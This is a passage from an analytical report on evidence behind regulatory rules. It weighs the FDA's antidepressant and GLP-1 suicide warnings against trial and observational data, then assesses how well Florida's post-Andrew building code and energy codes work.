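FDA slides list duplicates, missing details and unverified contents among the limits of the reports. A report also doesn't establish that the drug caused the event, since the illness or another medicine may have done so.

The larger problem is that analysts can't calculate the rate of harmful events from a count of reports alone. They also need the exposure (how many people took the drug and for how long) and the reporting rate (the share of harmful events that get reported), and the database contains neither.

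This matters for suicidal thoughts because they are common. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. If a million people take a drug that has no effect on mood, about 50,000 of them will still have such thoughts within a year. If doctors and patients report one case in 500, the FDA receives 100 reports. If they start reporting one case in 100 after a television programme suggests a link, the FDA receives 500, even though the drug still has no effect on mood.

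Reports can also mislead because doctors don't prescribe drugs at random. If psychiatrists think one antidepressant is safer in overdose, they will tend to give it to their most suicidal patients, so it will have more reports of suicide than other antidepressants. Researchers call this confounding by indication. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, considers it perhaps the hardest problem in the field. Adjusting for how many people take each drug doesn't correct it, because the patients given the drug thought to be safer really do die at a higher rate.

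Comparing a drug's users with users of a similar drug removes much of the problem. An analyst takes people who have just started one of two treatments for the same condition, counts events in both groups from the first prescription, and adjusts for recorded differences such as age and earlier illness. Patients in both groups have the disease and a doctor who thought they needed another drug, so the groups resemble each other far more than either resembles the general public. The method fails if doctors choose between the two drugs based on the risk under study. That can happen after a warning, when cautious doctors steer vulnerable patients away from the suspect drug, which makes it look safer than it is.

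### The trials behind the antidepressant warning

The antidepressant warning began with publicity, but the FDA justified it with trial data rather than reports. In October 2002 a documentary on the BBC programme *Panorama* linked paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain, to self-harm in some patients. The FDA asked the manufacturer for its trial data, and later asked other companies for theirs. Khan, Arora and Prasad explain that companies had data on children because a 1997 law had rewarded them for testing adult medicines on children.

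The FDA issued its antidepressant warnings in three steps, according to MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality*. In October 2003 it warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18 soon after they started treatment. In January 2005 it required a boxed warning on all antidepressants, and in May 2007 it extended that warning to young adults up to age 24.

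The FDA pooled 24 short antidepressant trials in children, with more than 4,400 patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, or one extra case for every 50 children treated. The relative risk was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). None of the children died by suicide.

An advisory panel reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adult patients. Among those aged 18 to 24, antidepressants led to about five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 people, twice the placebo rate, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. In the fullest version of the analysis, which covered 372 trials and 99,231 adults, the odds of a suicide attempt among adults under 25 were 2.3 times higher on the drug than on placebo. Overall, antidepressants had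 a roughly neutral effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour from ages 25 to 64 and reduced the risk from 65.

These figures come from Regulation's *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026), a reply to Khan and colleagues by Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad. All three are former FDA scientists who helped produce the analyses they defend, so they have both expertise and a stake in the dispute. The steady change in risk with age is still hard to dismiss, because chance or careless classification might make the risk look higher in one age group but is less likely to produce a steady change across all of them.

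Khan and colleagues raise three objections in Regulation's *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026). First, the companies had not designed the trials to measure suicidal behaviour. Second, results for most individual drugs were not statistically significant, and the paediatric trials of bupropion recorded no suicidal thoughts, although the drug carries the same boxed warning. Third, the FDA refused Khan access to the data when he asked to check the adult analysis. The second objection is weak for the class as a whole, because splitting a small number of events among nine drugs would make most results non-significant even if every drug doubled the risk. It is a stronger argument against putting an identical warning on every drug. The third objection is fair, and it applies to much of the FDA's work.

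Pies points out that companies usually exclude actively suicidal people from trials, so the group that doctors worry about most is largely unstudied. Counting suicidal thoughts and attempts together also makes the results harder to interpret, since most people who think about suicide don't go on to attempt it. The trials therefore establish that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour early in treatment for some young people, but they can't show whether the drugs increase or reduce deaths among young people over several years.

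### What doctors and patients did next

The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely in the first weeks of treatment, but they don't seem to have done so. Fewer than 5% of young patients had the follow-up contacts the agency recommended, the same share as before the warning. Only one study measured this, so the finding is tentative.

Treatment did fall after the warnings. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' outcomes and kept the 11 whose design could separate an abrupt change from an existing trend. *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* (Halsey, 2024) reports that depression visits and diagnoses fell by 20% to 45% in four studies that covered more than 12 million children and adolescents. Antidepressant use, which had been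 rising, fell by 20% to 50%. Three studies found increases in deaths by suicide or in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, with the poisonings used as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

The fall in diagnoses is the most informative of these results. A doctor who believed the warning might prescribe less but would have no reason to stop recognising depression. Khan and colleagues propose that doctors feared lawsuits. If a doctor prescribed the drug and the patient died by suicide, the warning could be read out in court, whereas a doctor who never diagnosed depression faced much less legal risk. Their evidence for this is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Diagnoses would also have fallen if frightened parents had stopped bringing their children in.

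Stone and colleagues have another explanation for the fall in prescriptions. Several popular antidepressants lost their patents at about this time, and companies cut spending on promotion by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, including people to whom the warning didn't apply. Soumerai and colleagues would call that a spillover from the warning, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart because the events coincided. News coverage, the BBC broadcasts and lawsuits also came before the boxed warning, so it is safer to attribute the fall to the whole episode than to the text on the label.

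*The FDA and ABCs* (Busch, Golberstein and Meara, 2011) used surveys of more than 100,000 adolescents to compare those the warnings were likely to affect with others. Adolescents with probable depression had grade averages 0.14 points lower just after the warnings than similar adolescents just before. The difference is small, but grades don't depend on how doctors code a visit, so it supports the idea that losing treatment did some harm.

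That independence is valuable because the warning changed the data used to judge it. If doctors diagnose fewer mild cases, the remaining diagnosed patients are sicker on average. If doctors reserve antidepressants for the worst cases, suicide attempts per user will rise even if the drugs are harmless. An analyst who followed only diagnosed patients or antidepressant users would conclude that the drugs had become more dangerous and that the boxed warning should stay. This is why the debate moved to deaths in the whole population.

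### Did the warning cost lives?

The widely quoted estimate comes from an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward. The analysis used US death certificates from 1990 to 2017, with 1990 to 2002 as the period before the warning and 2005 to 2017 as the period after. It left out 2003 and 2004, when the first advisories and headlines appeared.

In the first period the suicide rate at ages 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 to 4.2 per 100,000, or about 0.18 a year. At the start of the second period it was about 0.49 above the old trend, and by 2017 it had reached 7.2. From the gap between observed and projected rates, the researchers estimated 2,365 extra deaths in this age group from 2005 to 2010, and 3,593 at ages 20 to 24. Deaths from accidental injuries among adolescents kept falling at their earlier pace. This is evidence against a general change in the dangers young people faced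 or in how officials recorded deaths, but it doesn't rule out a new cause that affects only suicide.

These totals depend heavily on the projected line. A rate that falls by 0.18 a year from 4.2 in 2002 reaches 3.7 in 2005, 2.8 in 2010 and zero in about 2025, which nobody expects. The researchers stopped their count at 2010 because the projection grows less reliable with time, but the choice of line matters even in the first year, 2005, when the actual rate was 4.4. With about 43 million adolescents, that is some 320 more deaths than the falling line predicts, but about 90 more than if the rate had levelled off at 4.2.

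In *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, Plöderl and Hengartner searched suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 for changes in trend, using several algorithms that had no information about when the warnings came. For adolescents, one method placed changes in 1989, 2002, 2007, 2015 and 2017. The downward trend reversed in 2007, more than two years after the boxed warning. For young adults, it reversed in 2001, well before the boxed warning. A second, Bayesian method put the probability of a change between 2004 and 2005 at less than 10%.

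Plöderl and Hengartner accept that their analysis can't exclude a harmful effect, and conclude only that any such effect was probably too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Their algorithms also gave different results, as expected with fewer than 40 annual figures. The analysis is a good reason to distrust a precise number such as 2,365, but weak evidence that the true number is zero.

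The timing is the stronger argument against the claim that the loss of treatment was killing thousands. If it were, suicide rates should have been worst when prescribing fell. Stone and colleagues report that from early 2005 to the end of 2007, when prescriptions to young people fell by 20%, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19. Among boys in the same age groups, they fell by 29% and 13%. Prescribing returned to its old level by about 2011 and kept rising, but the steep increase in girls' suicides began only in 2013 or 2014. Boys' rates also rose but have since dropped by about 30% from their peak, although prescriptions to boys and girls followed similar paths.

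Khan and colleagues reply that new labels take time to reach pharmacies, and that the fall from 2005 to 2007 may have continued the earlier decline. The first point is weak. Doctors heard about the warning from the news, and the sudden drop in diagnoses, which is central to Khan and colleagues' own case, came with little delay. The second is possible, and the projection is built on the assumption that rates would have fallen further without the warning. Data from the United States alone cannot test that assumption.

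A comparison group might help, but there isn't a clean one. Khan and colleagues use people aged 55 and over, whose suicide rates rose less. Stone and colleagues reply that rates for men and women aged 55 to 64 rose by 25% or more between 2001 and 2021, in the same range as the increases attributed to the boxed warning. Older adults are also a poor comparison because their treatment for depression fell after the warnings too.

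Comparisons with other countries don't settle the question either, because the European figures fit both sides' arguments and the countries differ in too many other ways. European labels state that doctors should not use antidepressants to treat depression in people under 18, a stricter position than the American one, and suicide among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell from 2011 to 2022. Stone and colleagues take this as evidence that warnings don't raise suicide rates. Khan and colleagues take the same figures as evidence for their side, because European labels list the advice among ordinary precautions rather than in a boxed warning, and leave doctors free to prescribe. They add that antidepressant use among young people recovered after a brief fall. In Britain, for instance, it rose from 0.7% to 1.1% between 2005 and 2012.

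The warnings and the publicity around them probably reduced care for depressed young people substantially for several years, and some of them probably came to harm as a result. The claim that the boxed warning caused thousands of deaths rests on a projection that critics have good reason to doubt. It also can't explain the increase in suicides after 2012, when prescriptions were already higher than before the warning.

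### Where the antidepressant warning stands

The boxed warning remains in force. Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* (2026), a patient page current to the end of July, still describes it, and Mad in America's *Drug Safety Warnings* (2026) described it in November. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, contrasts it with the Canadian warning, which since 2004 has also mentioned harm to others.

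The FDA faces pressure both to relax antidepressant warnings and to strengthen them. Soumerai and colleagues want the agency to move the boxed text to the routine warnings or drop it. The US health secretary has told Congress that the box warns of homicidal behaviour, which Pies notes is inaccurate. Petitioners have asked for new warnings about antidepressant use in pregnancy. In May 2026 the FDA replied that it had been unable to reach a decision because the petition raised complex issues.

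Britain is making its antidepressant warnings more prominent. On 15 October 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced that the leaflets inside the packets will carry a boxed warning directing patients to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The agency also expects a patient card in or on each box of tablets, and plans a separate safety leaflet for 2027 that patients will receive at their first appointment about antidepressants (MHRA, 2026). It acted after patients and families raised concerns about how the leaflets communicate the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour and the risk of sexual problems that continue after treatment stops. Its chief safety officer said the aim was not to discourage use, and the FDA's aim in 2005 was much the same.

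### How the weight-loss warning arose and went

GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that the intestine releases after eating. The FDA approved the first one for type 2 diabetes in 2005, and later approved three for weight loss: Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The labels of those three listed suicidal thoughts and behaviour under Warnings and Precautions from approval. The labels of the diabetes drugs did not mention the risk, although some of those drugs contain the same active ingredients.

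Patients had reported suicidal thoughts on a variety of older weight-loss medicines, so the FDA put similar warnings on the labels of the newer ones (FDA, 2026). The older medicines worked differently from GLP-1 drugs, and nobody had found the risk in GLP-1 drugs themselves.

In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking GLP-1 drugs. A Reuters review that year found 265 such reports since 2010 in the agency's database for these or similar medicines, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. By the arithmetic above, 265 reports over 13 years is a tiny fraction of the suicidal thoughts that so many users would have had without the drugs, so the count can't show whether the drugs are safe.

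The agency's first look at the trials found no link, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, 60,338 on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

Pooling helps because precision depends on the number of events. If one patient in a thousand had suicidal thoughts or behaviour during a trial, the pooled trials would include about 60 cases on the drug and 48 on placebo, enough to rule out an increase of about 50% but not one of 20%. The large weight-loss trials also generally excluded people with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt, so trials alone would largely leave out the patients of greatest concern.

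Sentinel helped fill that gap. FDA researchers used claims from 10 data partners, covering October 2015 to September 2023, to compare 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes medicine that lowers blood sugar by making the kidneys excrete it. After adjusting for initial differences between the groups, they found no higher risk of intentional self-harm in the GLP-1 group. The result was similar among people who also had obesity.

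The cohort has its own weaknesses. Claims record self-harm only when someone gets medical care for it, and they miss most suicidal thoughts. Everyone in the cohort had diabetes, but many people who take Wegovy or Zepbound do not. Doctors may have kept GLP-1 drugs away from depressed patients after the alarming news in 2023, but few of these decisions could have biased the results because the study period ended about two months after the FDA opened its investigation.

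The trials and the cohort each covered part of what the other missed. The trials assigned patients at random and asked about suicidal thoughts as well as acts, while the cohort included very large numbers of ordinary patients. Their results agreed with each other and with the published studies the FDA reviewed. On 13 January 2026, two and a half years after it began to investigate, the agency asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. Lachman Consultants' *Warning to Be Removed from GLP-1 Labeling* (2026) observes that an FDA labelling notice typically means a warning is being added.

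### Why one warning moved and the other did not

For GLP-1 drugs, the FDA had to decide whether a stated risk was real, which it could do with its data. For antidepressants, the agency's analysis of the manufacturers' trials found that the risk is real for people under 25, so critics have to show that a prominent warning to doctors does more harm than a less prominent one would. A drug trial of any size can't show this, because it doesn't test the effects of the warning.

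Evidence about warnings is much weaker than evidence about drugs. The FDA introduced the boxed warning across the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. There was also no routine system for detecting a warning's side effects. In 2020 the agency was still working with Sentinel to build a tool that would detect them using interrupted time series.

The two cases also differed in who had to act. Two companies, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, make the three weight-loss drugs. A Novo spokesperson said the company was happy with the decision, and a drug without a suicide warning is plainly easier to sell. The antidepressant box covers dozens of products, most of them cheap generics whose manufacturers must copy the original brand's label. No manufacturer has much reason to pay for a trial that would benefit all its competitors. The campaign to change the box has come from academics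 and clinicians, who can publish articles and file petitions but cannot submit a new label.

The GLP-1 warning was also less prominent. It was in Warnings and Precautions, where Khan and colleagues want to move the antidepressant warning. Stone and colleagues doubt that the move would achieve anything, because doctors and lawyers would still know about the risk. They also defend the boxed warning on clinical grounds. A doctor who sees a young patient get worse in the first weeks may assume the dose is too low and raise it, when the drug is the cause. A prominent warning might prevent that mistake, but the only study of monitoring gives no sign that doctors watched patients more closely.

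Removing a warning seems to be harder than adding one, partly by design. FDA rules call for a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even without proof, and a company can add it before the agency approves the change. Removing it requires prior approval and, in practice, enough data to rule out a harm that matters. Ruling out a small increase in risk takes far more patients than detecting a large one. Incentives also favor keeping warnings. A company that drops one may face lawsuits from patients who are later harmed, and an official who approves the change may be blamed, while patients who went untreated because of an unnecessary warning rarely know it.

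The timing of these cases fits that pattern, though three cases are far too few to measure it. The antidepressant box came 15 months after the first advisory. The GLP-1 warning was removed 30 months after the investigation began, and the psychiatric box on bupropion lasted seven years, mostly because the required trial took that long. Bupropion also shows how specific the evidence for removing a warning must be. Its box about psychiatric effects in smokers was removed after the trial, but its box about suicidal thoughts in young people stayed because the trial had tested adults who wanted to quit smoking.

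Khan and colleagues argue that the only way to learn what the boxed warning on antidepressants does is to remove it and see what happens. Removing it nationwide would repeat the original mistake, because its effect would again be mixed up with everything else that changed in the same years. The British change offers a better chance to learn, because researchers could compare depression diagnoses, prescriptions and self-harm among young people in Britain with the same figures in European countries that don't change their leaflets, if they choose the outcomes and the start date before the new leaflets reach patients.

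## Building codes: Florida after Hurricane Andrew

The FDA could learn about weight-loss drugs from people already taking them, but engineers have to wait for a hurricane to learn whether a house will withstand one. A state can therefore enforce a building code for years without knowing how well it works. Florida tightened its code after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and storms in 2004, 2005 and 2017 tested the result.

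### How a code changes

Most American states base their building codes on model codes written by private organisations. The International Code Council, a non-profit, publishes several of the main ones and issues new editions about every three years. A model code has no legal force until a state adopts it, and states often amend the text. City and county officials enforce the code through permits and inspections.

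Adopting a new code adds a delay. Connecticut law gave officials 18 months from the publication of a new model code to update the state's version, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). California also runs an 18-month cycle, in which state agencies must justify each proposed standard under nine criteria, including that the cost to the public is reasonable for the benefit. None of the nine, as listed in the California Building Standards Commission's *AB 130* (2026), concerns what the previous edition achieved. New standards apply only to builders who seek a permit after the standards take effect.

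Most evidence about how well building codes work comes from surveys after disasters, when engineers inspect buildings in the storm's path and report what failed. The National Association of Home Builders' (NAHB) *Results: Florida* describes one such survey of 1,100 homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Homes built after 1994 had much less damage to roof and wall coverings than older ones. But more than 80% of the older homes also had little or no wall damage, so a survey needs many houses to measure how much a code helps.

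### From Andrew to a statewide code

Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. South Florida already had its own building code, which Miami-Dade County had adopted in the 1950s, but the storm showed that construction practices and enforcement had deteriorated over the previous 20 years.

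South Florida strengthened its building code in 1994. At about the same time, builders in other coastal areas began to follow the high-wind provisions of the Standard Building Code, an older model code. The state then wrote a single code for all of Florida, which took effect in March 2002, almost ten years after Andrew. It required stronger connections between roofs and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows and doors that resist flying debris.

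The legislature exempted cities in the Panhandle, the state's north-western strip, from some of the more expensive debris provisions, partly in the belief that violent hurricanes were less likely there. The storms of 2004 and 2005 discredited that belief, and some Panhandle cities began to strengthen their codes voluntarily. The state withdrew the exemption in 2007 (Simmons and Czajkowski 2019). It ended after five years, which is quick for a building rule, only because the storms came so soon.

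### The first storms

Four hurricanes (Charley, Frances, Ivan and Jeanne) hit Florida in 2004. The Florida Building Commission, which maintains the code, gave engineers $90,000 to find out how new homes had performed. Kurt Gurley of the University of Florida led a team that examined 200 homes in the areas with the highest winds and presented its results to the commission in June 2005. The university's announcement, *Research: Florida Getting Better At Protecting Homes From Hurricanes* (2005), describes the results.

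In Charlotte County, where Charley's gusts reached 150 miles per hour, nearly 30% of the surveyed homes built under the 2002 code had no shingle damage, while every surveyed home built under the previous code had lost some shingles. No surveyed home had serious garage door damage, and most had the reinforced doors that a recent rule required. In older neighbourhoods, the engineers saw many weaker doors that had blown off their tracks and let the wind in.

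The team also found that soffits, the vented panels under the roof's overhang, were a weak point in the new homes. Wind had damaged them or blown them out, and rain had soaked attics and ceilings. The commission learned within a year of the storms which part had failed and how, and Gurley expected it to consider soffits in its next revision.

The survey was less useful for measuring how much the code helped. Homes built under the code were at most about two years old when the storms came, while the comparison homes were up to ten years old. Gurley said it was difficult to separate the effect of the code from the effect of ageing.

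### Ten years of insurance losses

The main evaluation, *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018), examined insured losses from 2001 to 2010. It found that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%, saved $6 for every $1 of added building cost, and paid for itself in about eight years. An earlier working paper of the same title estimated savings of $5 per $1 and a payback period of ten years.

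The data covered about one Florida home in eight and included 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion. The researchers compared homes built before and after 2000. They also accounted for the wind speed and duration of 18 tropical storms and hurricanes, since a house that the storm missed provides no evidence about the code.

Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2021), in *Building for disaster*, explain that the 72% combines two effects. Damage was 53% lower in homes built to the code, and those homes were also less likely to have a claim. Together, the 72% and 53% figures imply about 40% fewer claims. The code may not explain all of that reduction, because insurers record a claim only when the damage exceeds the owner's deductible, and deductibles tend to be higher on more valuable homes.

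The adjustment for wind was rough. The team's wind records used a grid of cells 32 kilometres across, which is too coarse to capture the peak winds of the strongest hurricanes. Two houses in one postal code can also face very different winds if one stands on open ground and the other behind trees.

The age of the homes is a more serious problem. Florida's seven hurricane landfalls of that decade all came in 2004 and 2005, when almost every home built under the new code was less than four years old and very few other homes were. Ageing alone could therefore produce much of the gap. An insurance industry study after Hurricane Charley found a similar gap between homes built after 1996 and older ones. The newer homes had 60% fewer claims, and their claims were 42% less severe, which together amount to 77% lower losses. But many of them predated the statewide code, so the gap might be due to improvements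 to local codes in the 1990s or to newer roofs.

The estimate of savings also depends on the storms in the sample. The researchers assumed that the next 50 years would be as windy as 2001–2010, a decade that included two exceptionally bad years. Climate change could make that assumption too cautious. They estimated savings of about $2 to $8 per dollar spent, depending on the sample and on what counted as a loss. If only half of the 72% were due to the code, a saving of $6 per dollar would fall to $3, and the code would still pay for itself. The conclusion that the code was worth the money is therefore much more certain than any of the individual estimates.

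### A second test in 2017

Hurricane Irma let researchers separate the effect of the building code from the effect of ageing. In *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, Wolf and Takeuchi (2026) identified damaged homes from satellite and drone images, which showed the blue tarps owners put over damaged roofs, and from roofing permit applications filed within a year of the storm. Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) reports that the data covered more than a million homes in eight southern counties.

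Researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. By 2017, houses built in 2001 and 2003 were both about 15 years old. If ageing causes the damage, the share of damaged homes should change gradually with the year of construction. A sudden drop at 2002 would suggest that the code reduced damage.

Outside the counties with the older South Florida code, Irma damaged 6.8% of homes built in the three years before the code and 4.0% of those built in the first four years after it, a raw reduction of 41%. After the researchers allowed for the gradual trend and for differences between houses and locations, homes built under the code were about 22% less likely to suffer wind damage, so roughly half of the raw gap came from something other than the code. In Lee County, where drone images were sharp enough to measure the tarps, the damaged area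 per home was 27% smaller for homes built under the code, counting undamaged homes as zero. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of up to 45%.

Wolf and Takeuchi checked several other explanations. Homes' distance from Irma's path, elevation and lot size did not jump at the cut-off, so builders do not seem to have responded to the code by choosing riskier or safer sites. Houses that had survived Andrew did no better in Irma than houses built just after it, which is evidence against the idea that the older homes still standing are unusually sturdy.

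The 22% figure, a share of roofs, is probably an underestimate. Satellite images showed 81% of the largest tarps but missed most small ones, so the researchers counted many damaged houses as undamaged. The code also applies to replacement roofs, so by 2017 some of the older houses had roofs that met it. The 72% figure, a share of insured losses, is probably too high as an estimate of the code's effect alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but both are consistent with the code cutting wind losses by roughly a third to a half.

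*Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?*, by Dehring and Halek, found that houses on a barrier island that followed the minimum standards of the federal flood insurance programme suffered more damage than houses that predated the standards. One explanation is that people take more risks when they feel protected by a code or by subsidised insurance. Those standards are separate from Florida's statewide code, but the finding shows why it was worth checking where people built.

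### Enforcement as a separate cause

A building code reduces losses more when local governments enforce it well. The insurance industry grades local governments from 1 (best) to 10 on the strength of their building codes and how well they enforce them. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, used these grades to compare places under the same statewide code. They attributed a 72% reduction in losses to the code and a further 15–25% to strong local implementation.

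The second figure reflects more than enforcement, because the grade also depends on any local rules stricter than the state's. Wealth may also confound it. Simmons and Czajkowski found that cities with good grades tend to be urban, richer and better educated, and richer owners may maintain their roofs better regardless of inspection. The withdrawal of the Panhandle exemption is somewhat better evidence that state policy matters, since grades there improved most after 2007, though better grades do not necessarily mean less damage.

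A body revising a building code needs to know whether houses failed because the code was too weak or because builders ignored it. If builders ignored it, a stricter code will raise costs for those who comply without changing what the others do. A damage survey can distinguish the two causes only if the engineers check how each house was built. Gurley's team checked this, including the size and spacing of the nails that held the roof sheathing to the rafters.

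### Why the lag is so long

Owners of existing houses don't have to rebuild them when the code changes. The Sentencing Commission could make its drug amendments retroactive, but no legislature is likely to make millions of owners replace their walls. A new code therefore spreads through the housing stock only as fast as builders put up new houses.

If builders add new homes equal to 1.5% of the existing stock each year and nobody demolishes any, 14% of homes will have been built under the new code after ten years and 26% after 20 years. The share will take 47 years to reach half. If the code halves the damage to a home, a storm in the twentieth year will cause only 13% less total damage than it would have under the old code. Someone who looked only at statewide losses could easily miss that difference, because one hurricane can do many times the damage of another.

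Measuring how well a building code limits hurricane damage also requires a hurricane. A county with a one in 15 chance of a damaging hurricane each year has an even chance of going ten years without one. Florida's first major storms under the new code came little more than two years after it took effect, but the next hurricane after 2005 that Simmons and Czajkowski mention is Irma, twelve years later. The first survey appeared three years after the code took effect, the main insurance study after 16 years and the Irma study after 24.

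Sometimes the law lengthens the wait before new standards apply. California now lets a builder with an approved model home design keep using the standards in force at approval for up to ten years in the same city or county.

Roofs are the main exception because owners have to replace them. The statewide code applies to re-roofed homes, so it gradually reaches older houses through the part that wind damages most. WUSF (2024) reported on a federal study that found a newer roof was the best protection. This matters because wind accounted for 56% of insurance claims after Hurricane Ian in 2022, and flooding for the rest.

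Insurers push owners in the same direction. Some Florida homeowners with roofs more than 15 years old have struggled to find cover, despite laws that bar insurers from refusing it because of a roof's age alone. Insurers also take a percentage off the premium for upgrades, so the discount is worth more where premiums are high. Ge et al. (2026), in *Uneven Adaptation*, used data from the state's largest home insurer and found that the response came from wealthier households and those with lower upgrade costs. Insurance can reach older houses sooner than a code can, but it leaves out many of the people least able to pay for repairs.

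### Energy codes, where the data arrive monthly

It seems possible to evaluate energy codes without waiting for a storm, because every house has a meter. California introduced energy standards for new buildings in 1978, and other states followed. Engineers had forecast large savings, but in 2016 the economist Arik Levinson published a test of the forecasts using household data and found that the savings fell well short.

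The American Economic Association's *Have green building codes succeeded in saving energy?* (2016) describes how Levinson compared energy use in old and new California homes. New homes use more electricity than old ones, but they are also larger, have richer occupants and are more often in hot parts of the state. After adjusting for these differences, Levinson found that homes built after 1990 used 10–15% less electricity and 25% less gas than homes built before 1978. But homes in states with much weaker codes had improved by about as much, so most of the gain may not have come from California's code. Electricity use on hot days also rose slightly more in new houses than in old ones, the opposite of what better insulation should produce.

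One explanation is a change in behaviour that economists call the rebound effect. A family in a draughty house with a poor cooling system may open the windows on a warm day, while a family in a well-insulated house with efficient air conditioning may turn it on. The second family's added comfort is a real benefit, but a regulator who measures only electricity use will count it as a failure. Rebound can't explain every shortfall. A study of weatherised homes in Michigan found that the work tended not to pay for itself, even though rebound was small.

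Supporters of the codes disputed Levinson's result before it was published in a journal. In *California building codes* (2015), the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy responded to a draft and cited studies that had reached different conclusions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?* that what matters for planning is whether homes use more energy than the state's models predict, and that Levinson had not tested this. It cited an analysis that found they used slightly less.

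The most detailed reply, *Residential building codes do save energy*, used hourly electricity readings from 158,112 Californian houses in 2012–13. It found that houses built from 1980 to 1982 used 13% less electricity for cooling than houses built from 1975 to 1977, close to the saving engineers had forecast. Comparing houses built a few years apart is better than comparing houses built decades apart, for the same reason that the Irma study is better than a comparison of new houses with old.

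The two findings may be compatible. If cooling accounts for 15% of a house's electricity, a 13% saving on cooling reduces the total by only about 2%, and Levinson's survey of several thousand homes could easily have missed that. The reply does not show that later, stricter editions of the code saved as much energy as forecast.

Although monthly bills were available, Levinson's paper did not appear until 38 years after the first standards. Frequent data shorten the delay only if someone analyses them, and they do not remove confounding.

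### Pausing revisions

Legislators in several states have recently slowed the revision of residential codes, mainly to contain housing costs. The largest example is California's AB 130, which took effect on 30 June 2025. From 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031, it bars state bodies, cities and counties from adopting new building standards for homes, except in listed cases.

The exceptions are broad. The state can still adopt emergency standards for health and safety, the fire marshal's wildfire rules and any standard that takes effect in 2032 or later. It can also incorporate new editions of the national model codes, with the state amendments needed to make them work. NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) overstates the pause by describing a ban on all changes except for emergencies and wildfire. The pause most affects standards that originate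 in California, including local energy rules. Cities may keep existing local amendments, according to the California Building Standards Commission's *Information Bulletin 25-03* (2025), and may still adopt rules to protect homes from wildfire. Canary Media's *California cities face months of delays in building code approvals* reports that the law has delayed local efficiency rules by up to nearly a year.

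Good evidence supports the wildfire exception. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026) compared homes exposed to wildfires since 2000 across build years and across places with and without the state's wildfire codes, and found that the codes greatly improved a house's chance of survival. Comparing places as well as build years separates the effect of the codes from the effect of a house's age, but a long ban on new local standards will leave researchers fewer places with different rules to compare.

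Connecticut has gone further. A law its legislature passed unanimously in 2026 pauses adoption of model codes between the 2024 and 2030 editions and prepares for a six-year cycle, according to NAHB's *Connecticut Moves Toward 6-Year Building Code Cycle in Possible Trend* (2026).

Critics of the three-year code cycle argue that each edition raises costs for buyers who already struggle to afford a home and requires builders and inspectors to learn new rules. The Simmons team estimated in a 2017 working paper that Florida's code added about $3,254, in 2010 dollars, to the cost of an average new house, while Kobe University gives an average of $4,930. *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny* (Erickson 2026) adds that longer cycles would give cities time to evaluate how provisions work in practice.

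Wolf and Takeuchi's results give the cost side some support. The share of homes that Irma damaged fell by about a further 1.6 percentage points among those built after Florida's 2004 edition took effect in 2005. The 2007 and 2010 editions brought no clear improvement. Only about 2% of homes from those years had any damage, so there was little left to prevent, and a stronger storm might show a benefit. Still, the large gain came from adopting a strong code and strengthening it once.

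The safety argument is that every house built during a pause follows weaker rules and will stand for decades. At the construction rate used above, six years of building amounts to about 9% of the existing stock. Seven months before Irma, the Federal Alliance for Safe Homes published *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017), which argued for keeping the state's revision system. Czajkowski and colleagues argue that support for strong codes fades with memory of the last major hurricane, so the pressure to relax a code may be greatest after a long period without one, which provides no evidence about the code.

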